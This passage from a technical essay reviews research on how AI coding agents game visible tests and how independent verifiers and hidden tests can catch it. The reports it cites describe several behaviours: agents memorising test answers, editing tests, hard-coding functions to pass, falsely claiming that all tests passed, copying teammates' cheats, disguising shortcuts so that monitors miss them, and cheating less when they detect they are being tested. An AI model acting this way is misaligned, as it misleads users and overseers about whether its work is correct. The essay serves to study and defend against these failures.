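Mohsin and colleagues trained their model against tests that it never saw. On an ordinary project, an agent can usually read the tests, run them any number of times and edit them. If the work ends when those tests pass, the agent can finish by meeting the specification or by writing a program that passes without meeting it.

### Why visible tests become a target

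Suppose the shop's subtotals are always whole euros from 0 to 99, with either no discount or 20% off. That makes 200 possible orders, each with a fee of 0 or 5 euros, so there are 2²⁰⁰ possible shipping functions. Three tests with correct expected fees determine three of the 200 fees, so 2¹⁹⁷ functions pass, and only one of them is correct.

Most of these functions are absurd, and no agent would write them. What matters is how often an agent's drafts are correct, with probability c, compared with how often they are wrong but still pass, with probability w. If the agent writes fresh drafts until one passes, the program it submits is correct with probability

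c / (c + w).

With c = 0.3 and w = 0.1, this is 75%. On a harder task, c might fall to 0.05. If w stays at 0.1, only a third of the submitted programs are correct, although they all pass the visible tests. The formula is only a rough guide, because real agents revise their drafts instead of starting again. But it shows that visible test results can stay perfect while the programs get worse, even if the agent never tries to cheat.

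### The gap on large programs

Sion and April's evaluation gap compares how often programs pass a whole visible suite and a whole hidden one. Few large programs pass every hidden test, so Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compare the shares of tests passed instead:

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Their benchmark has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and, on average, 59 tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test might do all three in one query. The specification already requires the features to work together, so the hidden tests add no new requirements.

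Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by 27 to 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. This figure describes bad runs rather than typical ones, and the fit is loose (R² = 0.21). Some small tasks had features that were hard to combine, and some large ones split easily into parts. Weaker models had larger gaps. The strongest agents in the study ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, so current agents may do better.

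Giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, partly because the software running them often selected attempts by visible score. On the C compiler task, one run produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then selected a later program that stored the answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of those but none of the hidden ones.

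Adding tests of combined features to the visible suite narrowed the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help an agent that could do the work but lacked a reason to, and can backfire when the features are hard to combine.

### Is this reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking usually means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded, and the memorised compiler fits that description. But when they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, the agent had written features that worked separately but not together, as a person who ran out of time might do. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

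The hidden tests are also harder, since each needs several features to work at once. An agent that had never seen a test would probably also score lower on them than on the visible ones. The benchmark didn't include such an agent, so its results don't separate the effect of aiming at the visible tests from the difficulty of the hidden ones.

A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed 97.8% of the benchmark's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. Its developer had checked it against a standard collection of over 900 C programs, all of them valid, and not against this benchmark. Zhao and colleagues count the gap as reward hacking, but it looks more like an ordinary omission from the developer's tests than deliberate gaming.

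*TestJack* (2026), a system for checking coding benchmarks, includes a more cautious set of audit instructions. The auditor should "label mechanisms, not motives" and prefer the verdict "overfit or incomplete" when the evidence for a hack is ambiguous. The same caution seems right for Δ. Δ measures how much the visible score overstates the program's correctness, and finding out why requires reading the code.

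### The same task with and without the tests

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) ran the comparison that *SpecBench* lacks. They gave GitHub's Copilot agent a working web data table written in React and asked it to rebuild the table as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. The original program served as the specification, so the agent couldn't misread a written one.

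The researchers judged the result with 222 browser tests, which operated a small demonstration page that used the table. In some runs, the agent could start these tests at any time and see each test's name and whether it passed, but never the test's code. The researchers also checked whether the page used the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. They ran each of two models three times under each condition.

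| Access to the tests | Opus 4.7: tests passed | Opus 4.7: library bypassed or missing | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: library bypassed or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 runs | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 runs |
| Yes, with a warning that they are not the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 runs | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 runs |
| Yes, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 runs | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 runs |

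Without the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries. When they had the tests, the page behaved almost perfectly, but in seven runs the agent put at least one of the four functions directly into the demonstration page, and the library's own version was unused or didn't exist. In the run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them, and it delivered a real library.

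To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's resizing code in two programs with perfect scores. In one, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the page had its own copy of the code, while in the other, 12 failed.

In one run, GPT-5.5 delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, yet reported in its final message that the implementation was finished and 222 tests passed. The researchers counted 221. In another run, the agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Access to the tests also led Claude not to write its own. It wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without access and none in the six runs with it.

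Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests contained no errors and any correct library would pass them all. But the tests couldn't detect whether the code was in the library. A shop owner who asked for a fee function that the website and the phone app could share would face the same problem if the tests covered only the website. The study covers one task with three runs per condition, so it shows that this happens but not how often. It also shows a drawback to weigh before hiding tests, since the agents with access to them got dozens more behaviours right.

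### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents break an explicit rule to pass tests. It makes honest success impossible by altering the tests of existing benchmarks so that they conflict with the task. The alterations either change one expected value or add a second expectation that contradicts the first. In the shop example, the specification would require 5 euros for the discounted 60-euro order, while a visible test would require 0.

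The instructions forbid changing the tests and tell the agent to stop and explain if it finds a flawed one, so any pass counts as cheating. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that passed them but violated the specification. In 2025, GPT-5 did one or the other on 54% of the tasks that came from real software projects and had contradictory tests.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 29% of 348 tasks. The rate rose to 74% when the agent could read notes it had written during ten earlier jobs, in which the program was correct and the right repair was to update the out-of-date tests. A typical note included the advice "when a test disagrees, update the test". Claude Fable 5 was barely affected by its notes.

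Agents do sometimes need to update old tests, as the lkml case showed. The mistake here was applying a rule from one situation to another where the instructions forbade it. Liang and colleagues also found that such notes led agents to weaken correct tests that had caught broken safeguards, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights.

Rates of rule-breaking differ greatly between versions of a model. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined apparent passes on SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder software tasks, and reports that 73% of those by Claude Fable 5 broke the rules, compared with 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, which attempted a different number of tasks, the share was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had also detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol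 than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

A low rate of shortcuts may partly reflect a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment from November that measured shortcuts on a benchmark designed to tempt agents. Fable 5.2 took them in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in one environment where Fable 5.2 often cheated, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when a line in the prompt mentioned that the environment measured agents' behaviour. An agent working on a shop's website would not see such a line. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1.

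### Copying a teammate's shortcut

Agents that share a project can also learn shortcuts from one another's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using *ImpossibleBench* problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected value. The instructions forbade writing code to fit that test and let the agent stop and report it. Most of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna.

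Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When one added sentence explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and no such sentence. The added sentence described how most projects already work and didn't encourage cheating.

When agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' submissions, 94% of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record still cheated. Vaid thinks agents treat acceptance as permission, but also considers a simpler explanation, that the teammate's code was the only working example of how to pass, because every correct solution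 failed the faulty test.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Its rate of about 30% in peralice's benchmark suggests this behavior depends on the setting. Vaid also cites an experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Cheating carried over to new problems within a conversation. When shown an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on an earlier problem cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not. The difference shrank to 39% against 32% when a fresh agent received only the previous agent's notes. The notes in *The Memory Trap* had a much stronger effect, perhaps because they stated a general procedure.

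The experiments used short contest problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. But a shared code repository could work the same way. If one agent adds a special case for the 60-euro order and the change passes, every agent that later opens the file will see it.

### Locking the tests

Making the test files read-only stops an agent from editing expected values, but not from taking other shortcuts, such as adding special cases to the program. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, read-only tests worked best with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Unlike hiding the tests, making them read-only didn't reduce performance on ordinary tasks, so there is little reason not to do it.

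The lock has to stop the agent from changing anything that determines the test result, including the software that runs the tests. A person must still be able to change a locked test, because one with a wrong expectation will reject correct code until it is fixed.

### Hiding the tests

Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* reduced successful cheating to near zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they lost the information that failing tests provide. A project can limit cheating and still give the agent some of this information by showing it one set of tests and keeping another hidden for the final decision, as Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark did. Vaid recommends that a team's system label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

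The protection weakens each time the agent learns a result. Suppose the shop has ten hidden tests whose names reveal which orders they use, and the fee is always 0 or 5. If the owner reports which tests failed, the agent can work out all ten correct fees after one submission. If the owner reports only the number of failures, the agent can change one fee at a time and learn them all in about ten submissions. If the owner reports only whether the whole suite passed, the agent might need as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 submissions.

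*Building to the Test* reports a real case of such a leak. The agents never saw the tests' code, but the tests' names and results leaked enough information, and one agent ran the suite 114 times. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) describes a similar loop in which agents checked which test items had failed, wrote training examples to cover them and ran the test again. This loop accounted for 22 of the 24 rule violations by two models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

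An honest agent also benefits most from detailed feedback. Cuadron and Gupta's agents repaired far more failures when they were given the names of the failing tests. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent detailed results from some tests and tell it nothing about a final set until the work is finished. If the agent then revises its code in response to that set, the set no longer gives an independent measurement, and the project needs new tests.

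An agent may also find the answer elsewhere. In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents had to rebuild existing programs without copying them. When the agents had internet access, a panel of model judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code, even though the prompt had told them not to cheat.

### Instructions and monitoring

Strict instructions can greatly reduce cheating, but the effect varies by task. On contest problems, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% when it was told simply to pass all the tests and 1% when it was told to stop and report flawed ones. On real software projects, a similar change lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving GPT-5 a specific way to stop and ask for a person lowered the rate on those projects to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1 used this option much less.

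Prohibitions seem less effective against habits that a model learns in training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models on coding tasks and found that forbidding shortcuts delayed and reduced them but didn't prevent them. The models' written reasoning often hid or disguised what the code did.

That also makes monitoring harder. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in records of agents' work. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on software projects, where agents sometimes gave plausible excuses. In one case, an agent justified code that contradicted its task as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation.

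Asking agents to check their own work for shortcuts is no more reliable. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up graphics-processor code on one benchmark and improve methods for problems such as scheduling and packing on another. They measured how often the visible score improved but a broader hidden score didn't. When an agent reviewed its work after each apparent improvement, that rate fell from 79% to 59% for the graphics-processor code but rose from 44% to 65% for the scheduling and packing problems.

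### Other checks can become targets too

Any automatic check that an agent must pass to finish its work encourages the same behaviour. An agent that must reach a mutation score of 90% can declare the surviving mutants equivalent. If it must satisfy a set of relations, it can look for the easiest program that satisfies them. For example, a compression program that copies its input unchanged passes every round-trip test.

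Relations do have an advantage over fixed examples. A tool can generate new inputs for every run, so a program can't pass by returning memorised answers. New inputs force the program to follow the relation in general, but they don't make a weak relation stronger. The copying program would fail if the checks also included a hidden example that requires smaller output.

### A misreading needs no pressure

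The shop's original agent did none of this. Its tests matched its misreading, so it had no failing test to get around and no contradiction to report. Hidden tests would have caught the mistake only if whoever wrote them had noticed the discount clause.

A failing hidden test doesn't show whether the agent aimed at the visible tests or misread the specification, so a project that wants to know the cause has to vary the agent's access to the visible tests. If the agent was aiming at them, its hidden failures should change when it works without them, as the bypassed libraries disappeared in *Building to the Test*. An agent that misread the specification should make the same mistake with or without the visible tests, unless one of them happens to correct the misreading.

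## Does a separate verifying agent give independent evidence?

Hidden tests catch a builder's misreading of the specification only if the test author reads it correctly. A project can have a verifier, a second agent that checks the builder's program, write these tests. Verifiers find faults that the builder's own tests miss, and they seem to help most when they work from the specification before seeing any code. Starting the verifier in a new conversation helps little if it then relies on the builder's code, and using another company's model has given mixed results.

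### The parts of independence

Safety engineers have long had people outside the development team check critical software. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) calls independence the most misunderstood feature of this practice. IEEE 1012, the general standard for such checks, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, and its current edition (IEEE, 2025) sets different requirements for different integrity levels. According to Rapita Systems, DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires people who did not develop an item to do some of the verification, and more of it when a failure would be more serious.

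Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence to agents. Technical independence covers what the verifier has seen and which model it runs on. Managerial independence means that the builder's own process doesn't start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace financial independence with a requirement that the verifier's objective not depend on the builder's success. Splitting technical independence into three conditions gives five in total, and the shop could fail to meet any of them.

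| Part of independence | How the shop could fail to meet it |
|---|---|
| Separate context | The agent reviews its shipping function in the conversation in which it wrote it |
| No sight of the code | The verifier reads that free shipping starts at a subtotal of 50 and expects the same |
| Different model | Two copies of one model overlook the last clause for the same reason |
| No stake in a pass | The verifier earns credit whenever a release goes out |
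| Control outside the builder's loop | The builder asks the verifier to check only orders without a discount |

### Specification first, code second

Sion and April tested a verifier that works in two stages:

1. The verifier receives the specification and the name of the class to test, but not the code. It writes tests, which the system then freezes.
2. The verifier reads the program, which it can't change, and adds more tests. It also receives up to six mutants that survived its tests and can write tests to kill them.
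3. The system runs all the tests. For each failure, the builder receives the input, the program's behaviour and the requirement it violated, but not the test's code or a suggested fix.
4. The builder repairs the program or rejects the counterexample as contrary to the specification. This repeats for up to three rounds.

Suppose the shop's verifier applies the last clause and expects 5 euros for the 60-euro order with 20% off. The builder would learn that its function returned 0 for that order and that the total means the amount after discounts. It could still add a special case for that order, but a frozen test with another discounted order would still fail. The verifier doesn't suggest a fix because Sion and April think a verifier that repairs code becomes a second builder with the same incentives.

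The experiment used three small Python services with ten requirements each. Sion and April wrote the one for documents and payments, Mistral Medium 3.5 the one for room booking, and Qwen 3.7-Plus the one for equipment loans. The three services had 46 seeded faults in total. Each fault was a small edit to a correct program, and the edited program still passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. The verifier was either the same model in a new conversation or GPT-5.5.

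| Author of the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | All 46 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, specification and code together | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, two stages | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, two stages | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The same-model verifier's two stages raised detection from about 39 faults per run to about 44. The verifier detected 11 faults more often than the builder's tests did, one less often, and 34 equally often. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). On the loans service, the builder and all the same-model verifiers found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run, so verification could have added at most one more.

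The clearest example involves idempotency keys, which a client attaches to payments so that the service can recognise a retry and avoid charging twice. The specification tied keys to the user, not to the login session, so a customer who logs in again and retries should still pay only once. The builder implemented this correctly in every run but never tested it. One seeded fault tied the keys to the session, and another did the same to the markers that keep a user's place in a long list. Over five runs, the builder's tests detected these two faults in 0 of 10 chances, while the two-stage verifier detected them in 6 of 10.

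Some of the improvement may come from extra work. The two-stage verifier used about 126,000 tokens per run on top of the builder's work and, unlike the builder, received surviving mutants. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) recommends comparing separate roles with a single agent on the same budget. Sion and April did not make this comparison, so they can't separate the effect of a new context from that of a second round of testing.

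The experiment also couldn't test whether a fresh verifier would notice that the builder had misread the specification, which is the failure that matters most for the shop. All 15 of the builder's programs passed every visible and hidden test, so no program shared a misreading with its tests. The seeded faults resemble mistakes that someone might later introduce into correct code, so the results show only that a fresh verifier can protect correct code better than the builder's tests do.

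A verifier given both the specification and the code detected slightly more faults than one given only the specification. The code contained no mistakes for the verifier to copy, which may also explain why seeing it did no apparent harm.

Starting from the specification also made the same-model verifier more likely to raise an open question. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents service, including whether an empty idempotency key is valid. The same-model verifier raised that question in 3 of 5 runs when it saw only the specification, and in all 5 when it worked in two stages. Neither the builder nor the verifier that saw the code from the start ever raised it. The code has to do something with an empty key, so the question may look settled to an agent that has seen the code. GPT-5.5 never raised it either, despite starting from the specification, so the order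 of work isn't the only factor.

A verifier for the shop might similarly ask whether gift vouchers count as discounts, which could lead the owner to notice a mistake in the specification itself.

### A new conversation

Models judge their own work more leniently in the conversation in which they produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote fixes for GitHub issues and rated their correctness from 0 to 10. The probability that a working fix would be rated higher than a failing one was 0.99 when the model rated the fix in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in its next reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one reply. Guessing would give 0.5. Most of the difference came from higher ratings for wrong fixes. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause this bias.

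A reviewer can still judge code inaccurately in a new conversation. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers did little better than guessing, even though nobody had told them who wrote the code.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), a smaller study, also gives only partial support for fresh reviews. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right, was 28.6% for a review in a new session and 21.7% for a second review in the original session, a statistically significant difference. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the new session's score. Song excluded one of the three runs of that single review because its records could not be verified. Including it would have made the difference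 significant.

Song's fresh reviewer saw only the finished work. In the shop example, such a reviewer would see a function that makes shipping free for subtotals of 50 or more, but not the specification clause that reveals the mistake.

A verifier that has the specification may still follow the code instead. When Konstantinou and colleagues gave the model both the description and the faulty code in a new session, fault detection fell by 13.2 percentage points, about as much as when the model wrote its tests in the same session as the code. Starting a new session therefore had no apparent benefit when the model could see the code.

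The shop's verifier would face the same problem if it began with the builder's files. It would find code that compares the subtotal with 50 and a test that expects free shipping for the discounted 60-euro order. It might still notice the specification's last clause, but only after reading two files that contain the same error. A verifier that starts with only the specification is more likely to notice the clause, though it can miss it too.

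*AgentCoder* (2023) describes an early system that assigned programming and test design to different agents. The separate test designer wrote more accurate tests than an agent that did both jobs. This may be because doing both jobs distracted the single agent, or because its code biased its tests.

Sometimes a project has no written specification to give the verifier. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had a model infer a method's purpose from its code and write a description, then generated tests from the description alone. On 318 Java methods with real bugs, this produced more tests that exposed the bugs and fewer that enforced them. Adding the description without removing the code did not help much.

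In one case, a faulty method returned false when comparing two pieces of text with the same letters but different Java types. A model that saw the code wrote a test expecting false, while a model that saw only the description correctly expected true. A model can infer the right answer from the method's name, "equals", and ordinary programming knowledge. It would be unlikely to infer from such clues that a shop subtracts discounts before deciding who gets free shipping. If the shop's code got this rule wrong, a description inferred from the code would probably repeat the mistake.

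### The verifier's sources

A separate agent's findings can depend heavily on what it has read. Haeri and Ghelichi's tester caught all 30 faulty programs when it had the full specification as a checklist, but none when it had only the short task description and no advice about edge cases. *LLM-Based Test Generation* makes the general point that a checker with an independent source of information adds evidence even if it runs on the same model as the builder.

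The shop's builder and verifier would both read the same document, so the verifier would add a second reading but no new information. A checklist could make that reading more careful. When Haeri and Ghelichi's tester received the specification as a paragraph, the only faulty programs it missed were for splitting money. The tester had the relevant rule but didn't write a test that triggered the fault. Asking for one test per clause would make it harder for the shop's verifier to skip the definition of the total.

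*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that oracles based on the specification improved fault detection, but not enough to make the tests reliable without human checking.

Verifiers working in an existing project also need to know its file formats and function names. *Terminal-Universe* (2026), a system for creating agent tasks, lets its verification agent explore the project before the other agent starts. The verifier then writes up to 18 hidden tests. It may take expected values from the program's current behaviour only for things that should stay the same, and must use the task description for everything else. A shop adding discounts to an existing checkout could do the same, using regression oracles for undiscounted orders and the new specification for discounted ones.

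### A different model

The GPT-5.5 verifier performed no better overall than the builder's own tests and worse than the two-stage Claude verifier. Sion and April found 13 faults that the Claude verifier detected more often than the GPT-5.5 verifier, and none that the GPT-5.5 verifier detected more often. But GPT-5.5 used only about 70,000 tokens per run, compared with Claude's 126,000. The comparison can't separate the effect of using another provider from differences in ability or effort.

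Otterson's mutation experiment had the opposite result. The GPT critic did better than the Claude critic, though largely because of technical failures in one run. Each study compared only one pair of models, so neither can establish a general rule.

Neither study tested whether another model might read an ambiguous or easily missed clause differently, which is the main reason to change models. The experiments with multiple versions showed that programs by different models often share mistakes, so changing the model doesn't guarantee a different reading. A better test would have each model verify both its own programs and the other's, on tasks that builders sometimes misread.

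### False oracles and missed faults

More tests can detect more faults, but they also make it more likely that a wrong expectation will reject correct code. Sion and April simulated a release gate that blocked a program if any test failed. All 15 programs were correct, but the gate blocked 14 of them when it used the two-stage Claude verifier's tests. It blocked none when it used the builder's tests, but the builder had already made its program pass those tests.

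Most of these blocks came from an error in the test runner, which called every test function without arguments. Tests designed to run on a list of inputs therefore crashed no matter which program they tested. Of the 323 verifier tests that had seemed invalid, 282 had this problem. In one run, the builder identified the cause, rejected the counterexamples and left its code unchanged.

Once the researchers ran those tests correctly, the gate still blocked 8 of the 15 programs. Genuine false oracles made up only 0.7% of the two-stage Claude verifier's tests, and between 0.7% and 2.3% across all the verifiers. Even a low rate matters when one failure is enough to block a release. If a share q of tests is wrong, and the errors are independent, a suite of n tests contains at least one false oracle with probability

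1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.7% and n = 100, this is about 50%. The relation is only rough in practice. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of false oracles, yet its tests blocked no programs after the correction. Sion and April counted a test as a false oracle if the reference program failed it, but the builder's program may have passed some of those tests where the specification left the behaviour open.

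No final program became incorrect in their experiment, perhaps because the builder could reject counterexamples. A false oracle can do more harm if the builder has to satisfy it. In one of Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks, the correct duration format was "1h", but tests based on the short description expected "1h 0m 0s", so the repairs moved the code towards the wrong format.

Using the full specification reduced such errors. On three tasks with less obvious rules, tests based on the short description and advice to test edge cases rejected correct programs in 33% of checks, while tests based on the checklist rejected none. However, a verifier that tests only stated rules won't test important behaviour that the specification leaves out. It could report such behaviour as a question instead of making up an expected value.

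How many false alarms a project should accept depends on what a missed fault would cost. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer at OpenAI that deliberately misses some faults in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They weigh the benefit of a correct finding against the cost of checking it and the harm of a false alarm. Let p be the chance that a finding is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the further cost of a false alarm. Reporting the finding is worthwhile if

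pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0, or p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose checking a finding takes one hour and a false alarm wastes another two. If a missed fault would take up ten hours, the verifier should report findings that are more than 25% likely to be correct. If it would take up 100 hours, the threshold falls to about 3%. A team building a payment service should therefore accept more false alarms than one building a tool that formats text.

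OpenAI's reviewer runs on the same underlying model as the agent that writes the code. It comments on 36% of the code changes written entirely by that agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% for comments on human-written code. These figures suggest the reviewer remains useful on the model's own work, although developers may act on mistaken comments or ignore correct ones. In a separate test, the reviewer found more known problems in human-written code than in the agent's code.

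False oracles can also misdirect an agent that writes code to pass another agent's tests. In *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025), Claude 4 Sonnet wrote tests for the GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 wrote code to pass them, which solved 68.0% of the issues. The success rate was 93.3% on issues where every generated test failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Bad tests may therefore have caused many of the failures, but valid tests are probably also easier to write for easy issues.

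### Control over the verifier

None of these experiments varied the verifier's incentives or how much the builder controlled it, so the argument for those two parts of independence comes mostly from experience with human teams and from reasoning about agents. A verifier that benefits when the code passes has a reason to overlook faults. Rewarding it for each failure it reports would give it a reason to make up requirements, so that reward would need an outside check that each fault is real.

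A separate verifier can still be too lenient. In a 2026 account of building whole applications with agents, Anthropic describes an evaluator that operated each application as a user would. In early runs, it found real problems but then rationalized approving the work. An engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times before its judgements seemed reasonable.

In one comparison, the full system and a single agent each built a program for making video games. The full system's program produced playable games, while the single agent's had a broken play mode, but the full system cost more than 20 times as much. It also included a planning agent, so the better result can't be attributed to the evaluator alone. With a later model, the evaluator was useful on tasks near the limit of what the builder could do but unnecessary on easier ones.

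Before any coding began, the builder and evaluator in this system also agreed on what would count as finished. The builder proposed the work and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal, which gave the builder some control over the test of its own work. The shop's builder might propose that a 60-euro order with 20% off should ship free, and the evaluator would have to check the proposal against the specification to catch the error.

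Sion and April propose that a person approve the criteria instead. For each requirement, their "Verification Contract" lists claims that a test could disprove, the evidence needed to support them and any open questions. The shop's contract might state that an order with less than 50 euros payable after discounts always costs 5 euros to ship. The owner can check that sentence without reading any code. Their experiment didn't include contracts, so we don't know how well people would review them.

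The builder should also be unable to change what the verifier is examining. *WebAnything* (2026) describes agents that rebuild websites. Its system freezes each version before a verifier inspects it in a separate context. The verifier can't edit the code. It reports the action it took and the expected and observed results, then checks the revised version.

Separating checkers from developers can slow development. The US Air Force found that the further its independent checkers were from a development team, the longer their findings took to arrive, according to the National Academies. The National Academies also warned that deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to cut independent checks when the software needs more of them. A coding agent with a limited token budget could make the same choice if it decides when to call the verifier and how much work to give it.

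## Which checks can come from outside the agents?

A verifier that reads the shop's specification can overlook the same clause as the builder. Expected results that don't depend on how any agent reads the specification can come from an older program that people trust, from published tests or from the shop's owner. A formal proof can cover every possible order, but only for a condition that somebody has written down, and an agent that misread the task can write down the wrong condition.

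### A trusted program as the reference

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini describes a 2026 experiment in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. At first, each agent could pick a different failing test from existing compiler test suites. Then they had to compile Linux, which is one very large task, so they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

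Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler, as the oracle:

1. The test program compiles most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler.
2. If the resulting system works, the fault is not in the selected files.
3. If it fails, the test program recompiles some of the selected files with GCC and tries again, which narrows the search.

If a single file among 1,024 causes the failure, halving the selection each time finds it in 10 builds. Nobody has to work out what the machine code for any file should look like. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, so halving the selection could separate them and miss the fault. Carlini needed a further search to find those pairs.

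A simpler way to use a reference is to run the old and new programs on the same inputs and treat the old program's outputs as the expected values. Suppose the shop already has a till program whose fees the owner has checked for years. A tool could run thousands of discounted orders through both the till program and the agent's function, and report every order for which the fees differed. The owner has some reason to trust the till program's fees because of those years of checking, which a second agent's program would not have had.

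The till may not cover everything the new program has to do. If it predates discount codes, it has no fee to compare for an order that uses one, and a completely new product has no older program to compare against. The till may also have bugs. If it wrongly charges a 5-euro fee on an order of exactly 50 euros, a correct new program will fail the comparison, and an agent told to match the till will copy the bug. Sometimes an owner wants to keep the bug because other software depends on it, but that should be a deliberate choice.

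If a reference program is available, an agent can also use it to do the work. Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start on ordinary PC processors. This code must fit in 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. Carlini discloses this and describes it as cheating. The compiler would still pass a test that checked only whether Linux starts.

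Even a perfect reference program can reveal only faults that the chosen inputs trigger. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues give the example of a fault that affects one input in 10,000. A program with this fault passes 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. With a reference program, 30,000 tests take little more work than 1,000, and they would lower the chance of passing to 5%. But for nearly a decade, Java's standard binary search had a fault that appeared only with extremely large arrays, and nobody had tested it with one large enough.

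### Published tests and past records

For some tasks, other people have published inputs with their correct outputs. Encryption standards often come with such pairs, which programmers call test vectors. A conformance suite is a larger collection of tests that checks whether a program follows a standard. The people who wrote these tests never saw the agent's interpretation, so they can't have copied its mistakes.

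In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, John Regehr (2026) gives the example of JustHTML, a Python program that reads web pages. A coding agent built it against a large existing test suite. The result was impressive, but the agent had organised the code so badly that the project's author had to guide it through restructuring.

A program can pass a good test suite and still have serious faults. Carlini's compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. Regehr reports that it had 34 bugs "within easy reach" that made it produce wrong machine code. Regehr thinks the agents would have avoided these bugs if their tests had included Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random programs for testing compilers.

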